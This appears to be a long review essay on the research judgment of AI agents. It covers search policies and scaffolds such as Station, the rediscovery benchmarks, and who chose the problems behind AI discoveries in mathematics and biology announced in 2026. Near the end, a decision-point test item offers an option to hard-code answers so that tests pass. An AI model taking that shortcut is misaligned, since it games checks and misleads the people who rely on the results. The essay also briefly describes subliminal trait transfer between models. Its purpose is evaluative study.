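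Three experts who reviewed 25 of the labeled runs agreed with 95.7% of the labels. But they seem to have mostly judged labels the model had already produced, which is a poor way to find missing links. The chemistry case is more convincing than the percentages because the agent wrote down the contradiction itself.

### When agents do follow up

Agents sometimes investigate a surprising result and revise their beliefs. In two fifths of its labeled runs, Sonnet 4.5 revised a hypothesis because of evidence. In the shadow evaluations, the TabPFN agent checked a result that seemed to reverse its finding and found an error, and the Personas agent accepted a comparison that overturned its paper's main claim.

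In the TabPFN case, the surprising result cast doubt on a conclusion the agent was about to publish. Agents seem less suspicious of welcome surprises. One of Agon's agents reported that a model was learning because its training error had fallen from 0.37 to 0.09, although its success rate at the task was still zero. The FIRE-Bench agent that credited self-correction for GPT-4o's jump in math accuracy didn't investigate the oddly low starting score. People check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones, but these few cases aren't enough to establish that agents do the same. None of the studies tested for it by planting the same error where it would help the agent's conclusion and where it would hurt it.

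These follow-ups all corrected a mistake or replaced a wrong guess, and none led to a discovery. A possible exception is an unexpected finding in the research environment Station about adapter rank, which sets the size of small trainable additions to a network.

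## Is the judgment the model's or the scaffold's?

Both matter, but no experiment has separated them well. The model proposes ideas and interprets results, while the scaffold often determines which ideas are retried and how many failures are allowed before one is dropped. Someone reading the trajectory can easily mistake a rule in the scaffold for the model's judgment. In Station, where agents made the unexpected finding about adapter rank, the scaffold seems to have made a large difference. Another study reports that the scaffold had almost no effect.

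### How a search policy makes research decisions

A search policy is the part of a scaffold that decides which earlier attempt the agent extends, drops or repeats next. It treats a project as a tree, where each node is one version of the work and each new attempt branches from an existing node. The policy picks the node to branch from, and the model writes the new version.

Greedy search, which Karpathy's Autoresearch uses, keeps only the best version so far. Tree search keeps earlier versions and can return to them. Its best-first form always extends the highest-scoring version, while Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) also gives some weight to branches it has rarely tried. Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions and has the model alter some of them. OpenEvolve, for example, picks 70% of the solutions it alters from the best found so far, 20% at random, and 10% with odds that depend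 on their scores.

The developer also sets rules whose effects look like the agent's decisions in the trajectory. These rules can limit how many ideas the agent starts and how often it may repair a failed attempt, or set how long it must stay with a direction. The AI Scientist-v2, the successor to The AI Scientist, divides its budget in advance, with 10% for a basic implementation, 20% for tuning, 50% for "creative research" and 20% for testing which parts of the method matter. If it spends a fifth of a run adjusting learning rates, that may therefore be weak evidence of the model's own judgment.

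### The same model, stubborn or fickle

In an invented version of the arithmetic project, five versions of the work are within reach:

| Version | Change | Built on | Accuracy on distracting problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | – | 48% |
| B | Retrain on problems with irrelevant numbers | A | 50% |
| C | Delete irrelevant sentences before solving | A | 45% |
| D | Retrain with a lower learning rate | B | 51% |
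| E | Correct the deletion step, which also removed useful sentences | C | 60% |

Suppose the scores have no random variation and the model always proposes the same changes when it works from the same version. From A, it proposes B and then C.

Greedy search keeps B, then D, and continues from there. It never returns to A, so the model never has a chance to propose C. The agent looks stubborn because it keeps adjusting the retraining for very small gains.

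If the policy allows one attempt per idea, the agent tries B and then C, returning to A after each. It now looks fickle, because it drops retraining just after retraining helped and drops deletion after a single failure. With two attempts per idea, the agent would try B, D, C and E, and reach 60%. The model's proposals are the same under all three policies.

MCTS makes the developer's influence easy to calculate. It extends the branch with the highest value of

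average score + *c* × √(ln *N* / *n*)

where *N* is the number of attempts so far, *n* is the number in that branch, and *c* is a constant the developer chooses. The second term is larger for neglected branches. Suppose the policy rescales the scores so that 45% counts as 0 and 51% as 1, and further retraining keeps scoring 51%. With *c* = √2, it makes five retraining attempts before returning to deletion. With *c* twice as large, it makes three.

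### Search policies compared on one model

To compare six policies fairly, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used the same model (GPT-5.4), code editor and testing procedure for each. On each of 18 machine-learning tasks, an agent had 100 attempts to improve an established method. Each policy had three runs per task, for a total of 324 runs. The table gives the average gain over the starting method, measured on most tasks as a fraction of the distance between the worst and best possible scores.

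| Agent | Search policy | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist-v2 | Best-first tree search with a journal of past results | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy search | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Tree search that improves the best version or repairs a broken one | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist | Separate ideas with a capped number of attempts each | 0.132 |
| AIRA | MCTS | 0.132 |

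The simplest policy nearly tied with the most elaborate one. The rest of the ranking is fragile because one privacy task and one continual-learning task account for about five sixths of the gap between Autoresearch and the original AI Scientist.

Zou and colleagues suggest that greedy search works best where small changes often help, and broader search where most changes fail. They built an agent that searches greedily until its score stops rising, then explores several branches. It averaged 0.208, which fits their explanation, but its lead is small and they tested it on the same 18 tasks they had drawn the idea from.

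Agents that tried more kinds of solution didn't get better final results (the correlation was 0.01). Agents did slightly better if they moved further from the starting code or concentrated on fewer directions, but these correlations were weak (absolute values of 0.12 and 0.14) and, with twelve measures tested, could easily be due to chance.

Zou and colleagues had reported the opposite in February 2026, finding that agents that explored broadly did better on an earlier version of the benchmark with eight tasks. But those agents used different models, and Claude Code, which explored least, completed only 7% of its steps. An agent that stops so early has little chance to try varied ideas or to find a good one. When the later study applied the same diversity measure to agents that shared a model, its correlation with performance was 0.09 and not statistically significant.

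A 2025 study by Toledo and colleagues also found that the search policy mattered little. *ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that they replaced AIDE's search with MCTS or evolutionary search on MLE-bench, a set of data-science competitions, but kept the kinds of change that AIDE can request from the model. This brought only marginal gains. A better rule for choosing among versions may not help much if the available changes are all similar.

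A search policy also needs a reliable score. *AIRA_2* (2026) points out that when an agent uses the same validation data to guide its search and to choose the final solution, longer searches overfit that data. Open-ended research has no reliable score, so the scaffold has to guide the search in some other way.

### How Station steers its agents

Station uses commitment rules and scheduled criticism. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) describes it as a simulated research community. Three of its six agents run Gemini 3.1 Pro, two run Claude Opus 4.8 and one runs GPT-5.5. A run lasts 300 ticks, and in each tick every agent reads its messages and responds once.

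The agents choose their own directions, send experiments to a coding assistant, write to one another, and publish papers in an internal archive after an automatic review. Each agent leaves after at most 150 ticks, and a successor running the same model can inherit its notes. At the end, a separate GPT-5.5 agent combines the findings into a report of about 8,000 words.

Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from retreating to easier questions. The first is the Supervisor, a GPT-5.5 agent that takes the role after publishing a paper and can then no longer run experiments. The other agents must send it a proposal and commit to their direction for at least 60 ticks. Its instructions are to reject almost every request to change direction sooner and never to suggest directions of its own.

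The second mechanism, Meta Reflection, interrupts each agent every 50 ticks and temporarily switches its model to GPT-5.5, which reviews the agent's work in the role of an outside human expert. The prompts include a question about whether the agent is jumping between directions or stuck in a futile one, and a warning against "attractor tasks", such as formally ruling out a method that everyone already doubts. The TabPFN agent did something close to this in the shadow evaluations. People have therefore written a good deal of research judgment into Station's scaffold.

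### Three rediscovery tasks

Du and Chung took three questions from papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation. They gave the agents the materials to study each question, but withheld the findings and blocked internet access.

- **Planning:** does a network trained to play a box-pushing game form internal plans? (11 findings)
- **Low-rank structure:** can one approximate a language model's outputs for one text by combining its outputs for others, and use this to predict or generate text? (12 findings)
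- **Memory:** how do recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, represent time and forget old information? (10 findings)

One study compared Station with AI Scientist-v2 and with Codex Multiagent-v2, in which one main agent delegates work to others. Each system attempted each question three times.

| Findings recovered | Planning | Low-rank structure | Memory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
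| Station | 75.8% | 70.4% | 41.9% | 62.7% |
| Codex Multiagent-v2 | 6.1% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 15.4% |
| AI Scientist-v2, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2% | 32.4% | 11.1% | 20.6% |
| AI Scientist-v2, Claude Opus 4.8 | 19.2% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 17.2% |
| AI Scientist-v2, GPT-5.5 | 6.1% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 14.4% |

GPT-5.5 graded the reports. One of the planning paper's authors graded six of them without knowing which system had written each, and agreed with GPT-5.5 on 64 of 66 judgments. The grading therefore seems reliable, at least on that task.

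Station did best on findings that came early in an investigation. On the planning task, it recovered 99% of the findings about detecting plans inside the network, but only 61% of those about changing the network's behavior by altering the plans. On the memory task, the agents rarely explained how the networks forget. They often worked instead on improving memory performance, which gave them a number to raise. Du and Chung consider this a streetlight effect, the tendency to search where looking is easiest. Their evidence is more direct than rTaste's, because the original paper shows that the harder explanation could be found.

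The agents also spent time on questions that an expert thought unimportant. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 proposals that didn't overlap with the paper's findings and gave 75% of them a 1 or 2 out of 5, mainly because they focused on minor details. Another expert might have given higher ratings to directions the paper hadn't taken, but these ratings suggest that Station's success depended more on pursuing a few good directions than on consistently choosing well.

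### What made Station better?

Du and Chung ran the planning task three more times without the Supervisor or Meta Reflection. Recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and fell most for findings about altering the plans, which require an agent to build on earlier results. Agents stayed with one direction for an average of 55.5 ticks, down from 67.0.

Since they removed both mechanisms together, we can't tell which one helped. They report that after 71.7% of reflections, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their current direction, but not how often agents did this at other times, so we can't conclude from this figure that reflection was the cause. A more persuasive example is an agent that had been studying how the network keeps track of walls, which never move. After it was pointed out in a reflection that this had little to do with planning, the agent applied the same analysis to the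 boxes.

Even without the two mechanisms, Station recovered three times as much as the best rival system on this task, so about two thirds of its lead came from something else. The mix of models may have contributed. AI Scientist-v2 did poorly with each of Station's three models, so no single strong model explains the lead, but a combination might still do better. The internal archive, the coding assistant and the final report writer could also have helped. Du and Chung don't attribute the gains to Station's decentralized organization, because the systems differed in too many other ways.

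Du and Chung matched the systems on experiment time, so token use also differed. On the planning task, Station wrote up to 9.0 million tokens per run, while Codex wrote at most 4.3 million. The difference probably doesn't explain Station's lead, because after 100 ticks Station had written no more than 3.5 million tokens on that task and had already recovered 72.4% of the findings. AI Scientist-v2 often wrote more than Station did in a full run.

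The early results also complicate the claim that persistence mattered most. Across the three tasks, Station averaged 61.2% after 100 ticks and 62.7% after 300, so the last two thirds of the run added only 1.5 percentage points. Agents may have made later discoveries that didn't fit in the report or match the original paper. But if sustained work was producing the deeper findings, the gain would probably have been larger.

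Stephen Chung is an author of both Station and the planning paper, which supplied Station's best result and the only test without the two mechanisms. When he helped design the scaffold, he already knew what a successful investigation of that question looked like. Du and Chung also don't name the author who graded the reports and rated the proposals. But they fixed the list of findings before the runs, and Station led by a wide margin on the two papers that Chung didn't write. The planning paper may also have been in some of the models' training data, since it came out in April 2025 and their knowledge cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026.

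### Two questions without an answer key

Du and Chung also gave Station two exploratory questions and ran each once. The first was about subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated data. For example, a teacher model that prefers cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student model trained on those numbers through an adapter starts to prefer cats too.

The agents found that the trait transferred most strongly at intermediate adapter ranks, although a higher rank makes the adapter larger and might be expected to help. They also found that a few directions of change in the network's early layers carried most of the trait. Training only those layers restored transfer at rank 128, where it had failed. When Du and Chung repeated this experiment, the student named cats 30.2% of the time after early-layer training, compared with 4.4% when they trained all layers.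 The same approach worked for four other animals.

Human researchers independently reported the same rank pattern at about the same time. But later work, which Du and Chung cite, found that the pattern disappears if one tunes the learning rate for each rank and uses enough training data. The agents had noticed a surprise and proposed an explanation for it, but their finding, like the human researchers', evidently depended on particular training settings. The early-layer result, which Du and Chung believe is new, may depend on those settings too.

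The second question was how to stop models that answer questions about images from misreporting what the images show. The agents halved the output of certain components in the last two layers while the model read its prompt. Correct answers rose from 28 to 35 out of 40. When Du and Chung tested the same model on 1,000 new examples, it gained only 0.8 percentage points, although another model gained 12.7. Du and Chung had picked the promising findings by hand, so these cases show that Station can produce interesting results but not how often it does.

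### The case for the model

Ríos-García and colleagues attribute far more of agents' success to the model than to the scaffold. They built a statistical model to predict when agents would succeed in their eight scientific domains, and estimated reasoning ability from separate diagnostic questions for each domain. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the domain and scope of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

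The scaffold's small share isn't surprising, because the two scaffolds were nearly the same while the three models differed widely in strength. In one scaffold, the model wrote its reasoning and tool calls as a single stream of text, and in the other it made tool calls through a structured interface. Neither scaffold had a search policy or a supervisor.

A share of variance depends heavily on what one chooses to compare. Suppose two models succeed 20% and 60% of the time on average, and switching scaffolds changes success by 6 points. With equal numbers of runs, each factor contributes a variance of (difference/2)²:

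- the models contribute 20² = 400 and the scaffolds 3² = 9, so the scaffold's share is about 2%;
- if the models instead succeed 55% and 60% of the time, they contribute 2.5² = 6.25, and the scaffold's share is 59%.

The scaffold has the same effect in both cases.

Their trace-injection experiment is better evidence for the model's importance. They copied steps from an earlier successful run into a new agent's history and let it continue. On routine workflows, such as training a property predictor, one or two copied steps improved results. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, such as identifying a compound, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole successful run. This suggests that a scaffold can't make up for poor reasoning by giving the agent a good start, although the experiment didn't test a scaffold that keeps intervening.

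### How both results can hold

Ríos-García and colleagues changed how agents call tools, while Du and Chung changed which agents work together, what they remember, who criticizes them and when they may change direction. The scaffold can therefore matter little in the first comparison and a lot in the second.

The scaffold may mostly control how long an agent pursues an idea, while the model determines whether the idea is good. Station's agents stayed with their directions longer under the two mechanisms but still proposed many questions that an expert considered minor. Opus 4.6 likewise carried out a better training strategy once researchers told it to switch, but hadn't chosen one on its own. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

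Model and scaffold are also hard to separate because a scaffold can include another model's judgment. When GPT-5.5 reviews a Claude agent's work through Meta Reflection in Station, any improvement depends on both the rule that scheduled the review and the model that wrote it. Du and Chung chose GPT-5.5 for this role because GPT agents had seemed more rigorous and neutral in judging research.

Other comparisons don't show whether the judgment comes from the model or the scaffold. The Codex repeat of the shadow evaluation changed both at once, so it can't separate their effects. In rTaste, teams outperformed single agents, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

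### An experiment that could separate them

A crossed design would run every model in every scaffold, several times each, on the same questions and with the same budget. Here is an invented result, where each figure is the average share of findings recovered in ten runs:

| Invented data | Free to change direction | Must commit to a direction |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20% | 30% |
| Model Y | 40% | 70% |

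Model Y is 30 points better than Model X, averaged over the scaffolds, and the commitment rule adds 20 points, averaged over the models. But the rule adds 30 points for Model Y and only 10 for Model X, perhaps because Model Y has better ideas to commit to. This 20-point difference is an interaction, which a study with only one model or one scaffold can't detect. The model accounts for 64% of the variance between the four cells, the scaffold for 29% and the interaction for 7%.

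Repeated runs are essential. If individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 12 points, ten runs per cell give the interaction a standard error of 7.6 points, so an interaction of 20 points would be detectable. With three runs per cell, as in Du and Chung's tests, the standard error would be 13.9 points, and the study would probably miss an interaction of that size.

To apply this design to Station, researchers would test the Supervisor and Meta Reflection separately and together. They would use the same model for supervising and reviewing in every condition, so that only the agents' model changed when they swapped it. Experts could rate the agents' proposals blind, which would show whether the scaffold helps agents choose better questions or only makes them more persistent in pursuing the questions they choose.

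Even the small design in the table, repeated on three questions, would need 120 runs and roughly 8,000 hours of experiment time. This estimate is based on Du and Chung's 50 runs, which took more than 3,400 hours, or about 68 hours each.

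## Who chose the problem when an AI is credited with a discovery?

People chose the problem in the best-known AI discoveries of 2026. They usually also decided what would count as success and which results to announce. The agents often did the hardest part of the work, and some of the results are important. But news reports tend to credit the AI without explaining who made which decisions, so readers can easily mistake problem solving for evidence of research judgment in general.

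### Six choices behind a discovery

Before a discovery reaches the public, a person or an agent has to choose:

- the field, such as number theory or molecular biology;
- the question;
- the search space, meaning the data, candidate answers or methods to try;
- the success test, such as a formal proof or a lab experiment;
- which outputs to check, if there are too many to check them all;
- which results to publish.

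Unlike the six decisions in the arithmetic example, these choices are made outside the project itself. An agent can pick its hypotheses and tests well and still have no influence over anything on this list.

### One success in fifty tries

In an invented example, a company gives an agent 50 open problems and spends $300 on each. The agent solves one, and the company announces only that one. The public learns that an agent solved an open problem for $300, although the company spent $15,000 in total. A system that solves half of its problems could lead to the same announcement after two attempts.

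A low success rate also makes errors more common among the announced results. Suppose the company's reviewers mistake 5% of failed attempts for successes. The 49 failures would then lead to about 2.5 false solutions on average, so most of the announced solutions would be wrong. The better system would produce 25 real solutions from 50 problems and about 1.3 false ones.

Selective announcements are common in AI mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) calls solutions announced this way "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI's August 2026 post *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents "a selection of ten results" from tests on open problems. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI had asked the model to try "a bunch of open math problems".

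### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark with a fixed set of problems, so the number an AI solves can be compared with the total. The twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularized these problems. Bloom runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, and from the 652 that were still open, he chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult.

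The choice matters because Erdős problems vary widely. Many of those AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only small changes to known techniques. An earlier team had run an agent on all 353 statements that other people had translated into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The agent resolved nine. That team's list depended on which problems had been translated, and those are not necessarily the ones mathematicians most want solved.

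In the new benchmark, an agent must prove or disprove each statement in Lean. Five models got one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. At that rate, a solution costs about $10,000.

Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets and different setups. Astra ended up solving five of the problems, and the attempts cost over $220,000 in total. On those five, 14 of its 20 attempts (70%) succeeded. Including its 172 failed attempts on 56 of the other problems lowers the success rate to 7%. Someone who heard only about the solved problems would overestimate Astra's reliability.

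Epoch AI's benchmark web page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by October 29, many of them from a large release by OpenAI. Bloom chose the problems before any of these solutions were public, so they are better evidence of what AI can do than problems a company picks from among its own successes.

In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic chose 15 target proteins and had Claude design proteins that would bind to them. It reports that more than 20% of the designs worked overall, with success rates for individual targets ranging from zero to 90%. These figures are Anthropic's own, but they include the targets where Claude failed.

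### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI posed roughly 4,000 problems. The model had no choice about what to work on. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line of the prompt that tells the model to give a full solution even if the problem is open.

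Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives a success rate of about 9%, but this is only a rough guide. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, so the model may have solved other problems. Some of the published solutions may also be wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says that only 127 of the solved problems come with formal proofs, and that OpenAI hasn't released data on which problems the model failed to solve. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

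OpenAI reports that the average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. If each failed attempt took as long, the total including failures would be about 32 hours per family of results. The failures may have taken longer, since nearly all of Astra's failed attempts in Epoch AI's benchmark run used the whole budget.

OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland advises treating this as unverified until people outside the company can use the model and repeat the results. People edited the write-up of a result on the Riemann zeta function, one of a few exceptions to the standard procedure.

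Choosing each problem well mattered less here than in most research, because a company that can afford 4,000 attempts doesn't need to know in advance which problems it can solve. It still needed a supply of good problems, and mathematicians had spent decades deciding which questions were worth asking.

Competition influenced OpenAI's choice of its most famous targets, the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, OpenAI says it put its model to work on them only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. People made that decision, which committed millions of dollars of computing power, for reasons that had little to do with mathematics.

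### Claude's enzyme system and the Copenhagen group

Anthropic's agents had more freedom in a biology project the company announced in September. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to *Claude'un, yeni enzim sisteminin keşfine yardımcı olduğu açıklandı*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, the direction was to search a DNA database for "new and interesting" reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

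About 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked 20 for a closer look. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that one agent, looking at viruses that infect bacteria, noticed a row of short, repeated DNA sequences beside two genes, one for a known enzyme and one for a protein of unknown function. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists ran the lab experiments. They don't yet know what the system does, and no outside reviewers had assessed the preprint when Anthropic announced it.

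People chose the field, the type of enzyme and the database, while the agents decided which of 200,000 genes were interesting. That decision took research judgment, since the reported instruction gave no criteria for what makes an enzyme interesting.

But this is Anthropic's account, and a group at the University of Copenhagen has cast doubt on it. An expert in the group says his team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Claude's new finding matched the team's work, according to *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times.

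Whether Claude was first is a separate question from whether it worked independently. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports the company's position that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, but Claude appeared to be the first to recognize the repeats and the additional protein as parts of a larger system. If the Copenhagen group had already done so, Claude wasn't first, even if it knew nothing of their work.

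The discovery's independence depends on whether anything the group told Claude could have reached the agents, for example through training, which outsiders can't easily check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a similar but distinct system, so several groups were evidently close to such a finding. This makes it more plausible that Claude made the discovery by itself, but also makes the discovery less remarkable.

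### Two systems that propose their own hypotheses

Earlier human work can also provide evidence in a system's favor. Google's Co-Scientist, which the company described in *Nature* in 2026, is a group of Gemini agents that propose hypotheses, criticize them and rank them in a tournament. In one of Google's tests, researchers at Imperial College London asked it how certain DNA elements had spread among many species of bacteria. Its top hypothesis matched an answer the researchers had found in the lab but not yet published.

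In that case, the test was meant to check for a match, whereas the Copenhagen group's work casts doubt on Anthropic's claim to have found something new. In both cases, it matters what the model could have seen beforehand. Scientists also made more of the decisions in Google's tests. They set the research goals and, in a leukemia project, chose which of the suggested drugs to try in the lab.

The AI Scientist had the most freedom to choose its question. Its developers gave it the topic of a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference, and it came up with its own ideas within that topic. The developers picked three papers to submit, and the workshop accepted one.

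Lu and colleagues put the workshop's acceptance rate at 70%. If three average submissions each had an independent 70% chance, at least one would be accepted 97% of the time, and at most one would be accepted 22% of the time. One acceptance out of three is therefore slightly worse than expected for average submissions, though with only three papers this could easily be bad luck. The developers had also left out the generated papers they considered weaker.

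### Who made each choice

| Choice | FrontierMath Erdős | OpenAI's manuscripts | Claude's enzyme system | Google's Co-Scientist | The AI Scientist's paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field | People | People | People | People | People |
| Question | Bloom, from existing problems | OpenAI, from existing problems | People set a broad aim, agents chose leads | Scientists | The system, within the workshop's topic |
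| Search space | The agent chose the line of proof | The model chose the line of proof | People chose the database and enzyme type | The system proposed hypotheses | Mostly the system |
| Success test | A proof in Lean | Lean for some, expert reading for the rest | Lab experiments | Lab experiments or unpublished findings | Peer review |
| Which outputs to check | All, automatically | OpenAI | Agents narrowed the field to 20 | Scientists | The developers picked three |
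| Which results to publish | All, including failures | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and its partners | The developers |
| Whose account this is | The benchmark's makers | OpenAI's own | Anthropic's own | Google's own | The developers' own |

The agents had freedom mostly in the middle of the process, where they chose hypotheses, leads or lines of proof. People chose the field in every case and decided what to publish, although in Epoch AI's case they had committed to reporting every result.

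### What AI companies say about their own research

AI companies also say that people still direct their research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI says it has built an "automated research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that "people still set our research priorities". METR also found no evidence of agents setting research agendas at four frontier labs, but its assessment dates from May, before GPT-6 Astra, and practice may have changed since.

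Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. Writing code is mostly execution, so this figure is weak evidence of who decided what to build.

In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also says that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the second. Claude does this work under human supervision and could lead a project whose question a person assigned. To learn about its strategic taste, we would also need to know how often Claude picked the question.

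### Human scientists inherit questions too

One could object that this holds AI to an unfair standard. Doctoral students often get their questions from supervisors, and funders steer whole fields. A mathematician who proved one of Erdős's conjectures would get full credit, even though Erdős had posed the problem.

Solving a problem someone else chose can also take a lot of judgment. Problem 74 on Bloom's list concerns networks in which, after removing a few links from any finite part, two colors are enough to give linked points in that part different colors. Erdős and two colleagues asked whether such a network could still need infinitely many colors as a whole. They suspected it could, however few links had to be removed. Astra proved that if the number of links to remove is small enough, three colors always suffice. It had to decide whether to try to prove or disprove the experts' guess,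 and it succeeded by disproving it.

Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark measures solving problems, not finding them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering crucial lemmas, the intermediate results in a proof, is often much harder than proving them. But difficult proofs usually need good lemmas, so an agent that solves a hard problem has probably found some useful smaller questions along the way.

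An agent that proves an important conjecture deserves as much credit as a person would. But the proof doesn't show whether the agent can choose research questions, just as a student's record of solving problems set by a supervisor wouldn't. A company needs to know that when deciding whether to let an agent run a research program.

A discovery can also come late because nobody has chosen the right problem. According to a report that thezvi quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, which both came out before Astra, later proved one of OpenAI's ten August results in ordinary chat. Unless they looked up the proof, they could have made the discovery earlier, but nobody had asked them the question, or not often enough.

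A problem can be a poor choice even if an agent solves it. After OpenAI announced a solution to one of the Millennium problems, 28 Fields Medal winners criticized AI companies in an open letter for using open problems as benchmarks. They warned that this could close off lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. Mathematicians often value a problem for what they learn while working on it, whereas a company testing its model may care only whether the model solves it.

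### When agents choose for themselves

Clear cases of an agent choosing its own question are rare, and their results are modest. The AI Scientist is one such case. The agents in the study by Zhang and colleagues also chose their own topics, but none of their papers reached the standard of a top venue. In Station and in Anthropic's automated alignment studies, researchers supplied the main questions.

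The enzyme project comes closest to a case where an agent chose the problem and the result may be important. But people narrowed the choice to one type of enzyme, and the dispute over the Copenhagen group's work makes it hard to know how much the agents contributed.

These cases don't show that agents are bad at choosing problems. The AI Scientist and the agents in Zhang's study used older models than the one behind OpenAI's manuscripts and worked in a field where success is harder to verify than in mathematics. Nobody seems to have published a test in which the strongest 2026 models pick their own mathematical problems. A proof checker could rule out false results in such a test, but mathematicians would still have to judge whether the problems were worth solving.

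## How far can measurements of research judgment be trusted?

Measurements of research judgment are most reliable when they count something definite, such as how many cases an agent tested or how often it changed strategy. They are much less reliable when someone has to decide whether an idea was good, because experienced researchers often disagree about that.

### Six methods compared

| Method | What it observes | Who supplies the standard | Cost | Main weakness |
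|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert grading of whole projects | The finished paper | One or two experts on the question | Days of expert time, plus over $1,000 per run in the shadow evaluations | Few projects, and graders may prefer their own approach |
| Rediscovery | Which published findings or choices the agent reproduces | The original authors | Cheap to grade, but a run can take days | Good alternatives get no credit, and the model may have seen the paper |
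| Compute efficiency | GPU time needed to reach a score | An automatic score and human attempts | About $9,000 per expert attempt in TasteVal | People have already chosen the problem and the score |
| Forecasts made before results | How well a model predicts experiments | The measured results | One run per experiment, often under an hour | A predictable experiment may not be worth running |
| Decision-point tests | A choice between possible next steps | Outcomes of earlier runs, written rules, or human authors' choices | Low once the cases exist | The label may reflect luck or convention |
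| Coding of trajectories | Behavior during a run | The researchers who define the categories | Slow by hand, cheap with a language model | Coders have to interpret what they read |

Expert grading of finished papers covers the most decisions, because a paper reflects every decision behind it. Methods that examine single decisions need another way to establish the right answer.

### Forecasts made before the results

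Forecasts have the clearest standard, because running the experiment shows whether they were right. In rTaste, agents forecast only whether a result would pass a threshold. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) also asked models to predict the size of the effect. Five models received a working solution to a data-science competition, its score and a proposed change, and predicted the new score. The analysis covers 269 changes across eight competitions.

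The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change in score correctly 82% of the time, and its forecasts explained about half of the variation in results (R² = 0.49). It expected one new column of data to improve a score by 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. But it expected a change to a dog-breed classifier to lower the score by 1.29, and the score rose by 1.00.

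Under a simple bell-curve model, always running the idea with the highest forecast gives about √R² of the gain from running the best idea. Here R² is 0.49, so that is about 70%, which would be useful to a lab that can run only a few of its ideas.

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so part of the unexplained half is random variation that no forecaster could predict. But they had asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, and telling a harmful change from a helpful one may be easier than ranking several serious attempts at improvement, as a researcher must.

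### Testing one decision at a time

In a decision-point test, researchers pause a trajectory just before a choice and ask a model which of two next steps is better. Ideally, they would then run both branches several times to check the answer. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids these extra runs by using branches that agents have already run. Some come from two attempts at the same task that started alike and then diverged, with one passing and the other failing. Others come from detours, where an agent gave up one approach after a visible failure and succeeded with another.

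In one question, an agent has to repair a language model with corrupted word representations. The agent has noticed that the corrupted values are smaller than those in a healthy model. It could retrain only the corrupted part or test more ways of scaling the values back up. In the recorded runs, retraining cut the language model's error from about 10.5 to 7.38, while rescaling only cut it to 10.15. The model taking the test sees the history up to the choice, but not these results.

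GPT-5.6 Sol read the trajectories and proposed 4,657 choices, of which 1,809 met its own written criteria. Four other models then filtered out two kinds of bad question:

- **Trivial questions.** All four models could pick the better option from its wording alone. In one case, an option was to hard-code the answers to three problems and return nothing for the rest.
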